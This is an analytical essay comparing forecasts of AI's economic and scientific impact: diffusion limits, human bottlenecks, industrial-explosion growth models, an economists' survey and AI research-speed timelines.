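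Oettl treats research productivity as the product of four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing a solution and testing it. In medicine, AI has sped up design, so testing is now the bottleneck. Taken literally, the multiplication is too optimistic. It implies that ten times better design would bring ten times as many discoveries, which could happen only if testing kept up with all the new designs. Oettl expects testing to be less of a bottleneck in software, where it is digital too. The GitHub figures show that even in software, only a small part of a speedup may reach finished output.

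Some evidence suggests that output adjusts slowly. Releases rose gradually after developers adopted AI, as one would expect if finishing a product takes months, and the app-store data cover barely a year of widespread coding-agent use. A study by He and colleagues also found that gains grew with experience, and it detected no extra gain for AI users after new models came out. Demirer and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Among early users of the coding agent Claude Code, output jumped when a better model arrived, while autocomplete users showed no such rise during a period without model updates. Neither study cleanly separates the effect of experience from that of better models, because users gained experience during the same months that the models improved.

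Other evidence suggests limits that time alone may not remove. The share of the gain in commits that carried through to releases was 28 percent for autocomplete and 19 percent for interactive agents. That share may have fallen as the tools became more powerful, although the autocomplete figure is too imprecise to be sure. People also have a fixed amount of time to try new apps. A similar limit may apply to scientific papers. Oettl cites an analysis of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, but researchers engaged 22 percent less with follow-on work.

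For software production, slow adjustment seems the better explanation, because companies are already automating review and agents are taking on later stages. Users' limited attention looks like a more lasting limit. The drug evidence is too early to favour either explanation.

Better data could settle much of this. Researchers could follow the apps released in 2025 for several years, counting active users and serious faults as well as downloads. If people are still adjusting, releases per commit should rise over time even among developers who keep the same tools. A large company could also automate review for randomly chosen teams. If those teams then released more, human review had been holding them back, and if customers still used no more software, demand would be the remaining limit.

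In medicine, the most useful early evidence will come from comparing phase 2 results for drugs developed with and without AI that entered trials in the same years and have similar diseases and targets. By the same sample-size formula, detecting an improvement in the success rate from 40 to 50 percent would take about 400 drugs in each group. AI-focused biotech companies had completed only ten clinical trials, according to a PitchBook count cited by BioSpace. Evidence on total development time will take longer, because a drug that entered trials in 2025 would finish around 2035 at the present pace.

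## Forecasts and arguments about superhuman AI

The evidence from software and medicine is about AI that still depends on people to direct and check much of its work. Superhuman AI might overcome the limits that held those fields back, or it might reach them sooner. Forecasters disagree about which is more likely, even when they agree on how fast AI will improve.

### Speed limits on diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They think AI can transform society and still take decades to do so, because invention, innovation and diffusion each have speed limits. Besides the limits already described, Narayanan's slides list safety and researchers' tendency to crowd into the same few ideas.

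Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor have studied hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and these systems often fail in real use. A hospital that has bought one of these systems has good reason to test the next one slowly, even if it is much better.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published five months after the essay, distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company deploys a feature by making it available, but diffusion requires people to use it for something that matters. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day.

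That example also shows that some barriers can be removed quickly. Use of the thinking models rose sharply once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, so a small design change solved much of the problem. Air traffic control, another of their examples, is harder to fix. It still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are now obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor already assume that AI will keep improving, so they do not think an impressive new model should count against their view. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it keeps designing better versions of itself. But they doubt that even this would remove the limits outside the AI, such as the need for a hospital's approval.

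In 2025 they also thought that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That judgement now looks wrong, since AI appears to be speeding up its own development. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously but still does not expect any laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's central idea, that AI affects society only when people use it, is so general that they admit it can seem almost tautological. Their prediction that change will take decades is easier to test. If hospitals, courts and utilities rebuilt most of their work around AI within a few years, that would be strong evidence against it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields but accuses them of using this to play down AI's impact. The complaint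 is fair to the extent that a slow change can still be very large.

### Why better AI could make people a bigger bottleneck

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) is optimistic about AI's abilities but expects human bottlenecks to matter more as AI improves. He argues that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of drug approval would become the constraint.

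This example is a little too pessimistic. Even if regulators could approve only 50 drugs a year, companies with ten times as many candidates could put forward better ones, so patients would still gain. How much they gained would depend on whether companies could identify the best candidates before long and expensive trials.

Cowen also expects slow sectors to take up a growing share of the economy. He argues that as AI makes other things cheaper, a larger share of spending will go to universities, government and other institutions that adopt AI slowly.

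Cowen's other main argument is that when a team's result depends on its weakest member, people working with very capable AI will soon be the weakest members, and most of the AI's extra intelligence will go to waste. He makes an exception for calculations that AI can do without people, so the argument is much weaker if AI takes over the whole process. It still holds where the law requires a person to decide, as on a county board.

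Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to yearly growth, and thinks this would make the world very different within a few decades. But after thirty years, an economy that grows at 2.5 percent a year is only about 16 percent larger than one that grows at 2 percent, a difference of roughly seven years of ordinary growth. Cowen points out that American growth has stayed close to 2 percent through many earlier technologies. This is a good reason for caution, but people did the research and most of the other work throughout that period.

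### Decades of biology in a few years

Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts many of the same limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists slow experiments, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He still expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, because he thinks it will gradually find ways around most of these limits.

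That is a tenfold speed-up. By the stage-speed formula, even infinitely fast research could produce it only if the stages that AI leaves unchanged took at most a tenth of the original time. Clinical trials alone now take about ten years out of thirteen.

Running more projects at once does not solve this problem. If ten times as many drugs entered ten-year trials tomorrow, ten times as many might finish, but only after Amodei's period had ended. His forecast therefore depends on much shorter trials. He expects these partly because many trials are slow only because the drugs barely work, and a very effective drug would show its benefits sooner. The earlier example of a trial that shrinks from 32 to 17 months supports his reasoning, but the gain is far less than tenfold.

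Amodei is less confident about economic growth in poor countries, which is limited more by corruption, weak institutions and other human constraints. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people are a major constraint, although his essay is often quoted as the opposite of their view. They differ mostly on how much AI can achieve before it needs many people's cooperation.

### The industrial explosion

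Even superhuman research needs factories, mines and power stations to change the physical world. Researchers at Forethought call a rapid, self-reinforcing expansion of these an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide it into three stages:

| Stage | How production works | Estimated pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | AI tells human workers what to do | Output rises about tenfold within a few years |
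| Robot factories | Robots build more robots and factories | Output doubles about once a year |
| Nanotechnology | Tiny machines assemble products with atomic precision | Output doubles in days or weeks |

All three stages assume that AI can already do the thinking. The first also assumes that good instructions can make ordinary workers much more productive. David Manheim has objected that the best workers may be many times better than average, in which case the estimate is too low. But some of that difference may come from better equipment, which instructions cannot provide.

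The estimated doubling time for nanotechnology is based partly on how fast living things reproduce. One reader objected that evolution never optimized for the fastest possible rate, so engineers might beat it, just as they can build something faster than a cheetah. Living things prove that rapid self-copying is physically possible, but nobody has shown that machines could do the same while making useful products. The estimate for this stage is therefore much more speculative than the one for robot factories.

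Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also arrives at about one doubling a year, using data on American industry. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do. A simple equation shows what such a pace requires. If machines make goods worth a share v of their own value each year, owners reinvest a share s of those goods, and a share d of the machines wears out, then

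doubling time = ln(2) / (sv − d)

With v = 0.8 and d = 0.1, the machines double in about a year if owners reinvest everything. If owners reinvest only a quarter and consume the rest, doubling takes about seven years. Fast growth therefore depends on how much owners choose to reinvest.

Permits and construction add a delay of D years before new machines start to produce. The machines that begin work today then come from the smaller output of D years ago, and the growth rate g becomes the solution of

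g = sv × e^(−gD) − d

The same values for v and d give these doubling times:

| Delay before new machines start | Everything reinvested | A quarter reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years | 6.9 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 8.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 13 years |
| 10 years | 5.5 years | 18 years |

Even if every factory had to wait five years, a fully automated industry that reinvested everything would double in three and a half years, compared with about 28 years for the American economy at 2.5 percent growth. Delays like those in the grid queue would slow an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and companies could avoid part of the wait by applying for permits early.

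A fixed limit has a much larger effect. If authorities allowed only 100 new factories a year, the number of factories could not keep doubling, however fast robots could build them. Shortages of minerals, energy or land could impose similar limits. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss natural resources as one constraint on how far doubling times could fall.

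### Going around slow institutions

Companies might respond to such limits by building elsewhere. A firm whose managers and engineers were all AI would have few staff to relocate, so it could build in whichever country approved factories fastest. Governments might compete to attract it. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states would have a structural advantage, and whether one could still win the industrial race after losing the race to AGI. Such a state could take land, overrule objections and direct most of its output into new factories. Given the doubling times above, these powers would probably matter a great deal.

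This would work best for goods that people can ship. Pakistan did not need its own panel factories to have a solar boom, and it could have imported panels from a country where robots made them. But a transmission line from New Mexico to Arizona has to cross the land between them, and cheaper foreign steel would not resolve a dispute over routing it through the San Pedro Valley. Hospitals and homes also have to be where people need them.

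Permission to build quickly can also be insecure, as the lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Mississippi shows. A government with enough power to clear land for a company can also take its factories. An AI-run firm would have the same problem, because it would own buildings that a government could tax, inspect or close, and it would need courts to enforce its contracts.

Residents who are overruled can still lose their homes or breathe polluted air, and they may go to court, protest or vote for a new government. Where they can do none of these things, the project may go ahead sooner, but only because they bear the losses.

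Competition between countries could still change institutions. If one country's industry doubled every three and a half years and another's every 28, the first would grow nearly sixfold relative to the second within a decade. Governments that feared falling so far behind might relax their rules, as Germany did when it feared running out of gas. They might also restrict imports or negotiate limits on the robot industry.

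### What economists expect

Most economists expect growth to change much less than the industrial explosion would imply. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. It described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

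| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Their median growth forecast for 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days; rapid advances in solar cells | 47.4% | 2.6% a year |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% a year |

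Economists gave a combined probability of 61.4 percent to moderate or rapid AI progress. But when they forecast economic growth without assuming a particular scenario, their median was 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, barely above the recent 2.4 percent.

The two answers are consistent. Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives an average of about 2.5 percent. If economists raised the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and lowered the other two in proportion, the average would rise only to about 2.8 percent. Averaging medians is rough, but it suggests that news of faster AI progress would not change their economic forecasts much.

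The growth figures for 2025 to 2029 are a poor test of superhuman AI, because in the rapid scenario AI might reach that level only at the end of 2030. The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 allow at least fourteen years for adoption:

| Group | Median growth forecast for 2045–2049 with rapid progress | Typical range (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% a year | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% a year | 1.0–7.0% |
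| General public | 4.5% a year | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 5.3% a year | 2.3–9.3% |

The economists expect that rapid progress would make the American economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. This is a large gain, but growth of 3.5 percent has happened before, and no group's typical range includes anything close to yearly doubling. Doubts about robotics cannot explain the low figures, because the rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any home or factory.

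The economists' most common explanation was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute, which led the survey, reports that the economists thought AI's contribution to research had the most potential to raise growth. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs.

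Karger and colleagues also measured why the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 varied. Disagreement about how likely each AI scenario was explained only 0.3 percent of the variation, while disagreement about growth within the same scenario explained 16.1 percent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about the AI rather than the economics.

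However, the comparison probably understates disagreement about AI. Two people could answer about the same rapid-progress scenario while one expects AI to barely meet its description and the other expects AI to go far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that their website prominently displayed past growth figures, which may have pulled forecasts towards those figures. Only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed the survey, so people with more extreme views may be missing.

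### Forecasts of AI research in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects capability to arrive much sooner than most of the surveyed economists did. Some of its members wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact within a decade than the Industrial Revolution. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made two forecasts, both assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much:

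- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

Their main evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on a combined index of tests 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI.

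Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The figure follows from adding 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to the original pace:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

The result is sensitive to both inputs. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which would put AI's contribution between 1.08 and 2.5 times. METR also removed its evidence for the view that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration from the public report. The study is still strong evidence that AI progress has sped up at a leading company, but the size of AI's contribution remains quite uncertain.

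The group's forecasts have changed quickly. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) changed the dates only slightly. Less than three months later, the group brought the dates forward sharply because of the METR study. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a change this large suggests that the next study could move the dates again.

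### Dates for capability and dates for change

Even if a Superhuman AI Researcher existed in 2027, power lines, hospitals and factories might not have changed by then. At Steward Creek, for example, better AI might shorten the remaining design work, but the crews would still need permits and time to build.

Kokotajlo's own record shows why the two kinds of date should be kept separate. In 2021 he forecast what the world would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but his predictions about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. One person's record is limited evidence, but it fits their claim that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects.

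| Forecaster | Expected capability | Expected economic or physical change |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Continued rapid progress is possible | Decades |
| Cowen | Optimistic, with no date | Half a point of extra growth a year |
| Amodei | Powerful AI possibly as early as 2026 | 50 to 100 years of biology within 5 to 10 years of its arrival |
| Binder | No date; assumes AGI | Industrial output doubles about yearly after full automation |
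| Economists in the survey | 14 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 3.5 percent growth in the late 2040s if it happens |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | Larger impact than the Industrial Revolution within a decade, in the 2025 scenario |

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) suggests in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that the current revolution could take a century, one of the longest estimates of how long economic change will take. He thinks society resists change more than it did in earlier eras, and that most people have not yet received any tangible new goods from AI.

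### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether people will remain essential to the work. The weak-link models and Cowen's argument about teams both depend on people continuing to do some tasks. Binder and the Forethought researchers assume that machines will eventually do all of them. If they are right, a comparison with electricity is less useful, because electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them.

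They also differ on what slows institutions down. If the main problem is a shortage of skilled labour, growth could still be fast despite long delays once robots could build more robots. Cheap labour helps much less when people refuse consent. SunZia faced both a shortage of skilled labour and refusals of consent.

Economists who extrapolate from past growth implicitly assume that institutions will respond much as they have before, even if the potential gains become enormous. Supporters of the industrial explosion expect wealth and rivalry to change what governments allow. Germany has examples that support each view, with SuedLink fitting the economists' assumption and the gas terminal fitting the supporters' expectation.

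Evidence for or against these premises could appear before national growth changes. If a country allowed fully automated factories to expand freely and their output still took decades to double, supporters of the industrial explosion would have to identify an obstacle other than limits on expansion. If heavily regulated hospitals reorganised around AI within three or four years of its becoming reliable, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that such changes take decades would look much too slow.
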